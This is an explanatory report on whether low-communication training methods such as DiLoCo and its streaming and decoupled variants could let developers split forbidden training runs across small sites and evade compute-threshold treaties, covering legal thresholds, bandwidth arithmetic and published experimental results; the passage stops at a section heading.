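# Low-communication and decentralized AI training as a threat to compute-threshold treaties

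## What would a compute-threshold treaty count, and why is AI training usually done at one site?

A compute-threshold treaty is a proposed international agreement that would cap how much computation, or "compute", anyone may use to train an AI model. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and for the most capable models it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. No such treaty is in force, but the European Union and California attach legal duties to models above a set amount of training compute. Researchers have also drafted a full treaty that would ban training above a much lower amount.

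A compute-threshold treaty would depend on AI developers' habit of putting the chips for a big training run in one building or on one campus, where outsiders can find them. In recent years researchers have developed low-communication training methods, which let distant groups of chips train one model over ordinary internet links. If these methods work well enough, a developer could split a forbidden run among sites too small for anyone to register.

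### Two quantities, two thresholds

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and a language model learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the standard rule of thumb for the total:

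training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For example, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens took 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and usually compared with that of the H100, a chip made by the American company NVIDIA. One H100-equivalent is the capacity to do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The total number of operations and the rate per second are easy to confuse, partly because lawyers and engineers write "FLOPs" for both.

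A treaty can limit the total FLOP that go into a model, with a duty or a ban applying above that training threshold. It can also limit the capacity of a group of chips, with the owner required to register the group or accept monitoring above that cluster threshold. The training threshold defines the offence, but on its own it is close to unenforceable against anyone who wants to cheat, because the total builds up inside machines over weeks and an inspector who does not know where the machines are cannot measure it. The cluster threshold gives inspectors a list of places to visit and limits how fast anyone can compute outside those places.

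*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP. It would also require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared site, which the treaty body knows about and can inspect. Sixteen H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An undeclared cluster of this size could therefore reach the monitored range in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban threshold.

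That reasoning applies to one cluster working alone. If ten such clusters could cooperate without any loss, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks, and a hundred would reach it in about one week. The cluster threshold therefore offers protection only to the extent that small clusters cannot usefully work together.

### The numbers in law and in the draft treaty

Rahman collects the training thresholds that governments have adopted. Harned reports the cluster threshold from the former US order in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick.

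| Rule | Status | Training threshold | Cluster threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | In effect October 2023 to January 2025 | Reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Reporting for a single data center with 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gbit/s networking |
| EU AI Act | Law | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing above 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
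| California SB 53 | Law | Transparency and incident reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of existing models); approval and monitoring from 10²² | Declaration and monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |

The cluster thresholds are much further apart than the training thresholds. The American order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second is about 101,000 H100-equivalents, more than 6,000 times the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. The order was aimed at the handful of largest sites in the country, whereas 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in a small room. The thresholds differ because the rules have different purposes. A reporting law works reasonably well if the big developers report honestly, and the European and Californian laws have no cluster threshold, but a treaty between rivals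 has to work even when one party suspects the other of lying.

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵. Rahman also cites estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The draft treaty would have forbidden all four, the EU threshold covers all but DeepSeek-V3, and none reaches California's threshold. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Harned cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs $7–10 million and a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs $70–100 million.

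Scher and colleagues set the ban below the scale of training that many developers have already done because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate they use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, a range so wide that any fixed threshold looks provisional. The draft therefore lets a technical body change the thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China. The EU AI Act similarly lets the European Commission amend its threshold.

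Compute is a stand-in for capability. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training. A bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 does set its limits by capability. Its official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, defines the forbidden systems by abilities such as matching or exceeding human cognition across a broad range of tasks, and gives no compute figure. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements. Inspectors applying such a definition would still need something to measure during a training run, and compute is the obvious candidate.

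Training is also easier to monitor than use. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, a treaty body would therefore have to watch far more machines.

None of the points governments reported agreeing on in 2026 limits AI training. In September, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met in Shenzhen in November, Trump argued against regulating AI, saying rules might slow innovation, and Xi wanted humans to keep control of it, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs points out in the LessWrong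 post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The most concrete item, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not concern training. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and that still seems right.

### Why compute looked governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for using compute as a point of control. It argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies can supply it. Not all of these properties depend on large sites, so low-communication training does not threaten them equally.

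Larger computing sites are easier to detect. An AI supercomputer draws tens of megawatts and sits in a building that can cover several football fields, with large cooling equipment and a large grid connection. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a machine with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. At the same power per chip, 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly what sixteen households use. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably locate those with about 10,000. They consider the prospects unclear at 1,000 and think the task may become quite difficult below 100. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a cluster at the treaty's limit of 16 H100s is about a millionth of the total.

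Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. A chip in a garage is as excludable as one in a data center, but excludability is less useful to a government when many small owners hold the chips. When a few cloud companies hold most of them, officials need the cooperation of only a few firms to cut a user off, whereas with thousands of small owners they would have to persuade or compel each one.

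Decentralized training leaves compute only partly quantifiable. Inspectors can still count chips anywhere they have access, and each type of chip has a known speed. But Sastry and colleagues also write that a regulator can work out from a cluster's specifications whether it is capable of training a model of a given size. That inference fails if the cluster may be one of fifty working on the same model.

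The supply of advanced chips is concentrated in a few companies, regardless of the size of the sites where the chips end up. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for making advanced chips. TSMC relies on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. NVIDIA has designed over 90% of the main AI chips for data centers. In August 2026, Barnett still described the supply chain as extremely concentrated, and considered it much easier to track new chips at the factory than to find those already sold.

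Sastry and colleagues noted in a footnote that training spread across many data centers might undermine detectability if such training became more viable. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical controls on chips, called the assumption of centralized training "increasingly fragile" and said the detectability of frontier runs could erode within a decade. The survey also reports a more radical objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure.

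Mueller's conclusion goes too far if a large training run still needs many scarce chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that low-communication methods change where the chips can be located but do not reduce how many a developer needs. Controls on who may buy chips therefore remain effective. The draft treaty still has a problem, because its ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run of that size does not need many chips.

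Barnett states that for training thresholds to work, advanced models must require large, monitored clusters to train, and the models that people can train below the threshold must remain harmless. Progress in algorithms gradually weakens the second condition. Low-communication training threatens the first, and how seriously it does so depends on why developers gathered their chips in one place.

### Why developers train at one site

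Training starts from a model with more or less random parameters. Software feeds the model a batch of text and compares its predictions with the words that actually follow. It then calculates a gradient for every parameter, a number that shows how much and in which direction a small change in that parameter would change the error. The software adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, then takes the next batch. Each round is called a training step, or update, and DeepSeek-V3 went through about 235,000 of them.

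Training on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work among many. The simplest way is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. The groups compute different gradients because they process different text. Before the next step, they exchange and average their gradients, and every replica makes the same update. This exchange, called synchronization, keeps the replicas identical, so that many machines produce the same model as one very fast machine would.

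The cost lies in the size and frequency of the exchange. There is one gradient for each parameter, so every update involves sending a set of numbers as large as the model itself. Epoch AI calculated what happens if the groups of chips, called nodes when they stand in different places, have only a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. At 32 bits per gradient, with one transfer out and one back:

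time per exchange = 2 × 32 bits × number of parameters ÷ connection speed

If ten minutes per exchange is tolerable, the connection can carry 600 seconds × 60 million bits per second = 36 billion bits each time. At 64 bits per parameter, that allows a model of about 563 million parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million. A model of that size is very small by current standards.

For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, one exchange comes to about 43 trillion bits, which would take a little over eight days at 60 Mbit/s. Training used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. With one exchange per update, communication alone would take roughly 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000.

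The same exchange is much faster inside a data center. Rahman gives 400 Gbit/s as a standard connection speed there, more than 6,000 times that of the home connection. A single such link would carry the 43 trillion bits in under two minutes, and a data center has many links working in parallel.

The 5,000 years are a baseline that shows what a developer would have to change, since nobody proposes to train a large model over home connections in this way. The total time is the number of exchanges, times the bits sent in each, divided by the speed of the connection. A wealthy company can buy faster connections, but everyone else has to exchange less often or send less each time. DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication method, mainly reduces the number of exchanges by letting each replica train alone for many steps between them. Kryś and colleagues report that methods of this family often cut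 synchronization by a factor of up to 500. That would still leave ten years for a model of this size over a home connection, so developers would have to combine several such savings.

Bandwidth is the main reason to train at a single site, but Rahman mentions others. Technicians can maintain all the hardware in one place. If the chips share memory, a run is also less disrupted when one chip fails, so the developer has to save the state of the run less often. A developer determined to avoid inspection could give up these conveniences.

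The need for electricity, however, favors spreading training across several sites. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts in 2025 and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is very hard to obtain at a single location. Some leading companies had already responded by linking data centers. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. The companies with the most to spend thus have a legitimate reason to get better at training across distant sites.

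### Distributed and decentralized training

Policy writers often use "distributed" and "decentralized" interchangeably, but Kryś and colleagues propose distinguishing them by who is in charge. In distributed training, one party coordinates a run across physically distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many parties contribute chips, and the aim is to have no central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, which had contributors on different continents. Epoch AI, however, also uses "decentralized" when it discusses a single company linking its own data centers.

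Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol had become fully decentralized, since in practice some organisation still assigns work to the machines or some server still merges the results. Developers hope to reach a design in which anyone could join without approval, other participants would check the newcomer's work cryptographically, and the run would continue when machines dropped out.

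Distributed and fully decentralized runs use largely the same methods, but they pose different problems for a treaty body. A distributed run has a company or state behind it that can stop it and that other governments can hold responsible. A fully decentralized run might have no such party, and Kryś and colleagues worry that there would be no obvious way to shut it down. But a project that needs strangers to contribute chips has to make itself known to them, and the projects so far have operated in public, some with open dashboards. A secret treaty violation is therefore more likely to involve distributed training, with one well-funded party running many small sites, which is the case Rahman sets out to model.

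### Compute structuring

Kryś and colleagues call it compute structuring when a developer uses these methods to evade a reporting threshold by splitting a training run into parts that each stay below it. The term comes from banking, where structuring means splitting a large sum into deposits small enough that no bank has to report them.

A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds the draft treaty's limit whether the chips are at one site or forty, but a split run is harder to notice. In the version that Kryś and colleagues describe, a developer rents chips from several cloud companies at once, and each company sees a customer of moderate size. Kryś and colleagues think it might be possible to detect the pattern from how much data the rented machines exchange and with which addresses, but only with difficulty unless the cloud companies share information. If the developer owns the sites, there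 may be no cloud company to ask. Rahman argues that nodes below the monitoring threshold would escape detection by heat and electricity use, which leaves network monitoring and observation on the ground. Even if inspectors found one node, they might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run.

Part of the gap comes from how the rules are drafted. As Harned reads Executive Order 14110, one of the provisions that used the 10²⁶ figure applied only to models trained in a single data center above the cluster threshold, so a run divided between two sites could have fallen outside it. California's SB 1047, a bill that never became law, kept the same numbers but dropped the single-site condition. Scher and colleagues go further and treat chips in different places as one cluster if their owners network them to work together. Wording like this makes clear whether a divided run is a violation,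 but inspectors still have to find the run. Kryś and colleagues judge that low-communication methods make structuring significantly more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

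## How does DiLoCo let distant machines train one model?

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) lets replicas of a model train alone for dozens or hundreds of steps between exchanges. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in November 2023, and many later methods for training over slow connections build on it. The basic idea comes from an older method called local SGD.

### From local SGD to DiLoCo

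Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model by repeated small adjustments along the gradient. In local SGD, each replica takes several of these steps alone before the replicas average their parameters and continue from the average. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 1993 and lists several names under which researchers have reinvented it since. The best-known use of local SGD is federated learning, in which many phones jointly train a model while their owners' data stay on the phones.

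Replicas that train on different data drift apart, and the average of several good models could be a bad one. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that local SGD works for convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the lowest error. For these problems, it needs no more gradient computations than synchronized training, and it can cut the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. That factor is about 485 for a run of 235,000 steps, like DeepSeek-V3's. But a language model's error is not convex, so the proof is only a guide. In early experiments, Ortiz and colleagues (2021) found that local SGD with 16 replicas made image classifiers worse, even when the replicas trained alone for only eight steps at a time.

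Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made two changes. Each replica trains with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which adapts the size of the adjustment to each parameter. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, then does the merging. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared parameters.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
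3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with, and the replicas average these differences over the network.
4. The outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared parameters. This is the outer step, and the next round begins from its result.

Let θ(t−1) be the shared parameters at the start of round t, θᵢ(t) the parameters of replica i at the end of it, and k the number of replicas. Then:

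Δ(t) = (1/k) × [(θ(t−1) − θ₁(t)) + … + (θ(t−1) − θₖ(t))]

θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ(t))

Δ is called the "outer gradient" because the outer optimizer treats it like a gradient, although it sums up H steps of parameter changes. If the outer optimizer just subtracts Δ from the shared parameters, θ(t−1) cancels and the result is the average of the replicas' parameters, as in local SGD.

DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, in which the outer optimizer keeps a running total of past outer gradients. Each round, it shrinks the total by a tenth, adds the new outer gradient, and moves the shared parameters along a mix of the two. With the settings Douillard and colleagues chose (momentum 0.9, outer learning rate 0.7), a component of the outer gradient that stays the same every round eventually moves the parameters seven times as far per round as plain averaging would. Components that reverse direction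 each round largely cancel.

In the DiLoCo researchers' tests, plain averaging and Adam, another common optimizer, both did clearly worse than Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer. The researchers conjectured that Nesterov's correction may be especially useful when each outer gradient covers hundreds of steps. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google (2026) later found, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, that the outer gradients of different replicas are almost at right angles to one another, which suggests a more concrete reason. The average of k such vectors is only 1/√k as long as each of them, so with eight replicas plain averaging shortens the step by about 65%. The replicas agree on only a small part of the update in any one round, but momentum lets that part build up over many rounds.

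### What the method saves

At 16 bits per parameter, one outer gradient for a model with 10 billion parameters is 160 gigabits. Sending it over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes 160 seconds, and receiving the merged result takes about as long. If a training step takes 23 seconds, replicas that exchanged data at every step would spend 320 seconds communicating for every 23 seconds of computing, and their chips would be idle more than 90% of the time. If they exchange data every 100 steps instead, they compute for 2,300 seconds between exchanges, and the transfer adds about 7% to that time in each direction. Exchanging every 500 steps reduces this to 1.4%.

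For a model of this size, even the 60 Mbit/s home connection in Epoch AI's calculation might be usable. A transfer would take 44 minutes, which is 23% of the computing time between exchanges if exchanges happen every 500 steps.

The saving also depends on how fast a node computes. For the same batch of data, a node with fewer chips takes longer over each step, so it needs less bandwidth to keep its chips busy. Small sites, which concern a treaty body most, are therefore the least likely to be held back by their internet connections. But every node must hold a complete copy of the model, and small sites may not have enough memory for that.

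### The 2023 experiments

The first models trained with DiLoCo were tiny, with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters. Douillard and colleagues trained them on C4, a public collection of web text. In the main experiment, a 150-million-parameter model first trained normally for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas of it then trained for 64,000 steps each and merged every 500 steps, so they exchanged data only 128 times. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point in a text, and lower perplexity is better.

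| Method after the first 24,000 steps | Time | Compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, eight times the batch | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas, exchange every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than data parallelism with the same compute and a five-hundredth of the communication, but spending that compute on one long series of steps produced an even better model. Douillard and colleagues explain that merging many replicas is like training on a very large batch, which uses data and compute less efficiently. Giving each replica a smaller batch to compensate would make its training unstable.

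Adding replicas soon stopped helping. Perplexity was 15.02 with eight replicas, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64, although 64 replicas used eight times as much compute as eight. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

The method also tolerated interruptions. When each replica missed half of its exchanges at random, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. When the researchers added or removed replicas during training, the quality of the final model depended on the total compute and hardly at all on when that compute was available. An inspector who shut down one site would slow such a run but not stop it.

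State-of-the-art models in 2023 were about a thousand times larger than the ones DiLoCo was tested on. Douillard and colleagues expected DiLoCo to work even better on larger models because they thought the replicas would interfere less with one another, but they had not tested this.

### The penalty for many replicas

Charles and colleagues, also at Google, tested it in 2025. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas, and tuned the settings separately for each combination. The replicas merged every 30 steps. Every model got 20 tokens per parameter, so adding replicas did not add compute, as it had in the 2023 experiments. They then used the fitted trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The largest of these runs took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a hundredth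 of the amount the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban.

The table gives the change in loss, the error that training minimises, relative to data parallelism. The last column converts the eight-replica figure into compute.

| Model size (parameters) | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute needed with 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2× |
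| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 1.5× |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25× |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not run | – |

A small difference in loss converts to a large difference in compute. On Charles and colleagues' fitted curve for data parallelism, loss falls in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Compute grows with N², because a model twice as large is also trained on twice as many tokens. The compute penalty is therefore the ratio of the two losses raised to the power 2 ÷ 0.0953 (about 21), so making up for a 1% higher loss takes about 23% more compute. Epoch AI estimates that eight replicas need about 1.5 times the compute, which fits the middle of the tested range but looks somewhat pessimistic for models of several billion parameters.

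Two details make the penalty look worse. DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, beat data parallelism at every size because the outer momentum improves training. A developer with one large site could use that version too. Eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters needed about 1.36 times as much compute as the single-replica version. The penalty for four replicas also stopped shrinking as models grew, rising from 0.18% at 4 billion parameters to 0.29% at 10 billion. That may be noise, since the researchers predicted the settings for those two sizes instead of tuning them.

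An evader with small sites would need far more than eight replicas, unless several sites shared one. Charles and colleagues also fitted a joint formula in which loss grows with the number of replicas to the power 0.0116. Extended to 64 replicas, it implies about 5% more loss than with one replica, and matching the one-replica loss would take about 2.7 times the compute. The 2.7 figure is a rough guess, because this simple formula gives the same percentage increase in loss for all model sizes, which contradicts their data, and it was fitted to runs with at most eight replicas.

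They also varied the interval between exchanges from 1 step to 300. An interval of one step gave the highest loss, but beyond that, longer intervals raised the loss, though less for larger models. Using a simulation, they estimated that keeping chips computing at least half of the time while training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 324 Gbit/s of bandwidth with data parallelism and 1.7 Gbit/s with DiLoCo exchanging every 300 steps. No one in this line of work has checked model quality at that size.

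### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo replicas rarely exchange data, but when they do, they send the whole model at once. The connection sits idle for most of the round, then carries a burst of data while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads this transfer out over time.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers each and merges them at different times, so the connection carries only part of the model at a time. For example, with two fragments that each merge every 100 inner steps (H = 100), the replicas merge the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged version arrives a few steps later, each replica blends it with its own version, which it has trained further in the meantime. The replicas also compress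 the outer gradients to 4-bit numbers before sending them, which is called quantization.

The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, using two replicas that synchronized every 100 steps. The model reached a loss of 2.45, the same as with data parallelism, and scored 54.2% on a test of common-sense reasoning, against 53.9% with data parallelism. The replicas exchanged 11 terabytes in total, 400 times less than the 4,418 terabytes exchanged with data parallelism. The researchers calculated that the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1 Gbit/s connection, while data parallelism would take 1,097 hours, or more than six weeks. With an infinitely fast connection, both would take 6.75 hours.

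The losses and test scores come from real training, but the running times come from a simulation of the network. So does the paper's claim that the required bandwidth barely grows with the size of the model. In the simulation, 1 to 5 Gbit/s was enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, while data parallelism needed about 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s respectively. A larger model has more data to send, but its training steps also take longer, which leaves more time for sending. The simulation covers only the connections between data centers.

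Memory limits the size of model that a small node can train this way. DiLoCo stores five numbers per parameter, compared with three for data parallelism, because it also needs the shared parameters and the outer optimizer's running total. In Streaming DiLoCo, a node can keep most of the extra numbers in ordinary computer memory and load only the fragment it is merging, which cuts the overhead on the AI chips from 66% to about 2%. The three basic numbers still take up about 1,100 gigabytes for a model of 100 billion parameters, close to the total memory of sixteen H100s. Larger models would not fit into a node at the draft treaty's limit unless several nodes shared a replica.

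Dividing the model into fragments helps with stability as well as bandwidth. A replica can apparently handle late updates to a few layers at a time, but not to the whole model at once. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to let replicas keep training during the transfer without fragments. At 1.5 billion parameters and a delay of five steps, training broke down after about 900 steps with one set of settings and after about 500 with another.

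### Decoupled DiLoCo

In both versions, all replicas must still merge at the same time, so a broken or slow site holds up the others. In April 2026, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team published a version without this requirement. It divides the chips into "learners" that each train a replica at their own pace. A central synchronizer running on ordinary processors keeps the shared parameters.

After every step, each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has completed. When a fragment is due for merging, the synchronizer waits only for a minimum number of learners, called the quorum. It fetches the fragment from those that have reported, gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, performs the outer step and sends the new fragment to everyone. The learners keep training throughout. A learner that returns after a long failure copies its state from a healthy one and catches up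 on the merges it missed. The experiments used 24 fragments, each due every 24 steps, so one fragment was being sent to the synchronizer at every step.

The team usually set the quorum to one learner and added a grace window, in which the synchronizer uses any spare time before the fragment is due back to wait for more learners. Without a grace window, the synchronizer often merged a single learner at a time. In a test with two generations of chips running at different speeds, this lowered the average score on vision tests from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding the window brought the score back up to 37.0% without making the chips wait for one another.

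#### What the team simulated

Decoupled DiLoCo's main selling point is its resistance to hardware failures in very large systems. The team measured this as goodput, the share of available chip time spent on useful training. All goodput figures below come from a simulation in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, one fails every 13 seconds.

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
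|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whole run stops at each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| 1, run continues without the failed chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

At 2.4 million chips, the fair comparison is between 40% and 86%, because large developers already know how to continue training without failed chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, instead compares 27% with 88%, which makes the older method look worse than it should.

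These gains matter most to the largest companies. A secret run might use a few thousand chips, and at the same failure rate a system of 1,600 chips would have a failure only every five or six hours. Such a run would benefit more from sites being able to drop out and rejoin without a restart.

The bandwidth figures are simulated too. For a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers with one-second steps, data parallelism needs 198 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit outer gradients. With five-second steps, the 4-bit version needs 0.17 Gbit/s, about three times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example.

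#### What the team ran

The model-quality results come from real training runs, on the order of a thousand chips, in which software injected artificial failures. In the main test, the team trained a model of 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. That takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which would fall within the draft treaty's monitored range. Without failures, the model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo on eight learners averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.8% on vision tests, against 70.1% and 58.7% for data parallelism. With failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, it scored 69.8% and 58.6%. At 9 billion parameters the two methods were again close, with Decoupled DiLoCo 0.2 points ahead on text and 0.9 behind on vision.

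The 5-billion-parameter models' scores diverged more after the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The Decoupled DiLoCo model did much better on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%) and worse on a broad test of knowledge (18.6% against 21.4%). With only one model per method, it is hard to tell how much of this is chance.

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across four regions of the United States. Douillard puts the connections between the regions at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing internet links between data centers can roughly provide. Training ran at about the same speed as with all learners in one data center, and more than 20 times faster than data parallelism over the same links. The team calls the comparison with data parallelism somewhat contrived, because nobody would attempt that method across regions without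 reserving more bandwidth. The comparison with a single data center is more informative because it confirms, on real links, that the transfers can finish while the learners compute.

This is good evidence that a company can train one model across several of its own large sites, but weaker evidence that the same would work across many small sites. There were only eight learners, and Google controlled all the sites, the links between them and the software.

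The whole run also depends on the central synchronizer, which other researchers are trying to remove. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026), each replica merges with only one or two randomly chosen others after each round. The replicas are never quite identical, but information still spreads to all of them because the partners keep changing. With 30 inner steps, the results came close to DiLoCo's, and a replica with a slow connection could take fewer steps to avoid delaying its partners. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* uses similar approximate merging to reduce the time chips spend waiting. These methods bring training closer to the fully decentralized design that Kryś and colleagues found no example of in 2025, although the replicas in Cagnasso and colleagues' version still have to coordinate who exchanges with whom.

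### Where merging loses quality

How many sites can usefully take part depends largely on how merging many replicas affects the model's quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) draws on research on model merging, in which developers combine several finished models, each specialised in a different task, into one. A DiLoCo round has the same structure, since the replicas start from a common model, diverge during training, and are then combined into one. Merged specialists are known to interfere with one another, and the interference grows with the number of models and the length of their separate training. DiLoCo's performance similarly degrades with more replicas and more inner steps.

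Horoi and colleagues therefore tried five methods from that field in place of DiLoCo's simple average. Two of them discard part of each update, and they did worse the more they discarded. The best, Iso-C, adds the updates together and then evens out the sum's strength across directions, so that a few dominant directions no longer outweigh the rest. The researchers combined Iso-C with Nesterov momentum and called the result IsoLoCo. It beat DiLoCo at equal compute, and its lead widened with the number of replicas, up to 128. It narrowed the gap to data parallelism but did not close it.

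The Decoupled DiLoCo Team had tried Iso-C a few months earlier and found it worse than simple averaging. The team suspects that such methods suit models that have trained apart for a long time, whereas its own learners merge some part of the model at almost every step. The team instead averages the lengths of the outer gradients separately from their directions, so that the merged step does not shrink as replicas are added. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average text score from 52.7% to 54.5% and the vision score from 28.2% to 33.6%. Eight learners still scored higher on the vision tests, at 37.6%. The team expects larger models and more training data to reduce the difference.

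Part of the penalty comes from splitting the batch among replicas, and better merging cannot remove it. Horoi and colleagues keep the total batch fixed, so each replica's share shrinks as replicas are added. Their 178-million-parameter model uses batches of about 524,000 tokens. With 128 replicas, each gets roughly 4,100 tokens per step, or two passages of text, which give only a very noisy estimate of the right direction in which to adjust the weights. Larger models use larger batches, which can be split among more replicas. The batch for their 1-billion-parameter model is four times as large. That is one reason to expect the penalty to keep falling with model size, but the published tests with 16 or more replicas stop at about 2 billion parameters.

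## How far can compression and splitting the model reduce the traffic further?

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each exchange still carries one number for every parameter. Gradient compression makes each exchange smaller. It does not help a node whose memory is too small for a full replica. Developers can split the model among several such nodes, but the nodes must then exchange data for every passage of text, and that data is harder to compress.

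### Sending less of each update

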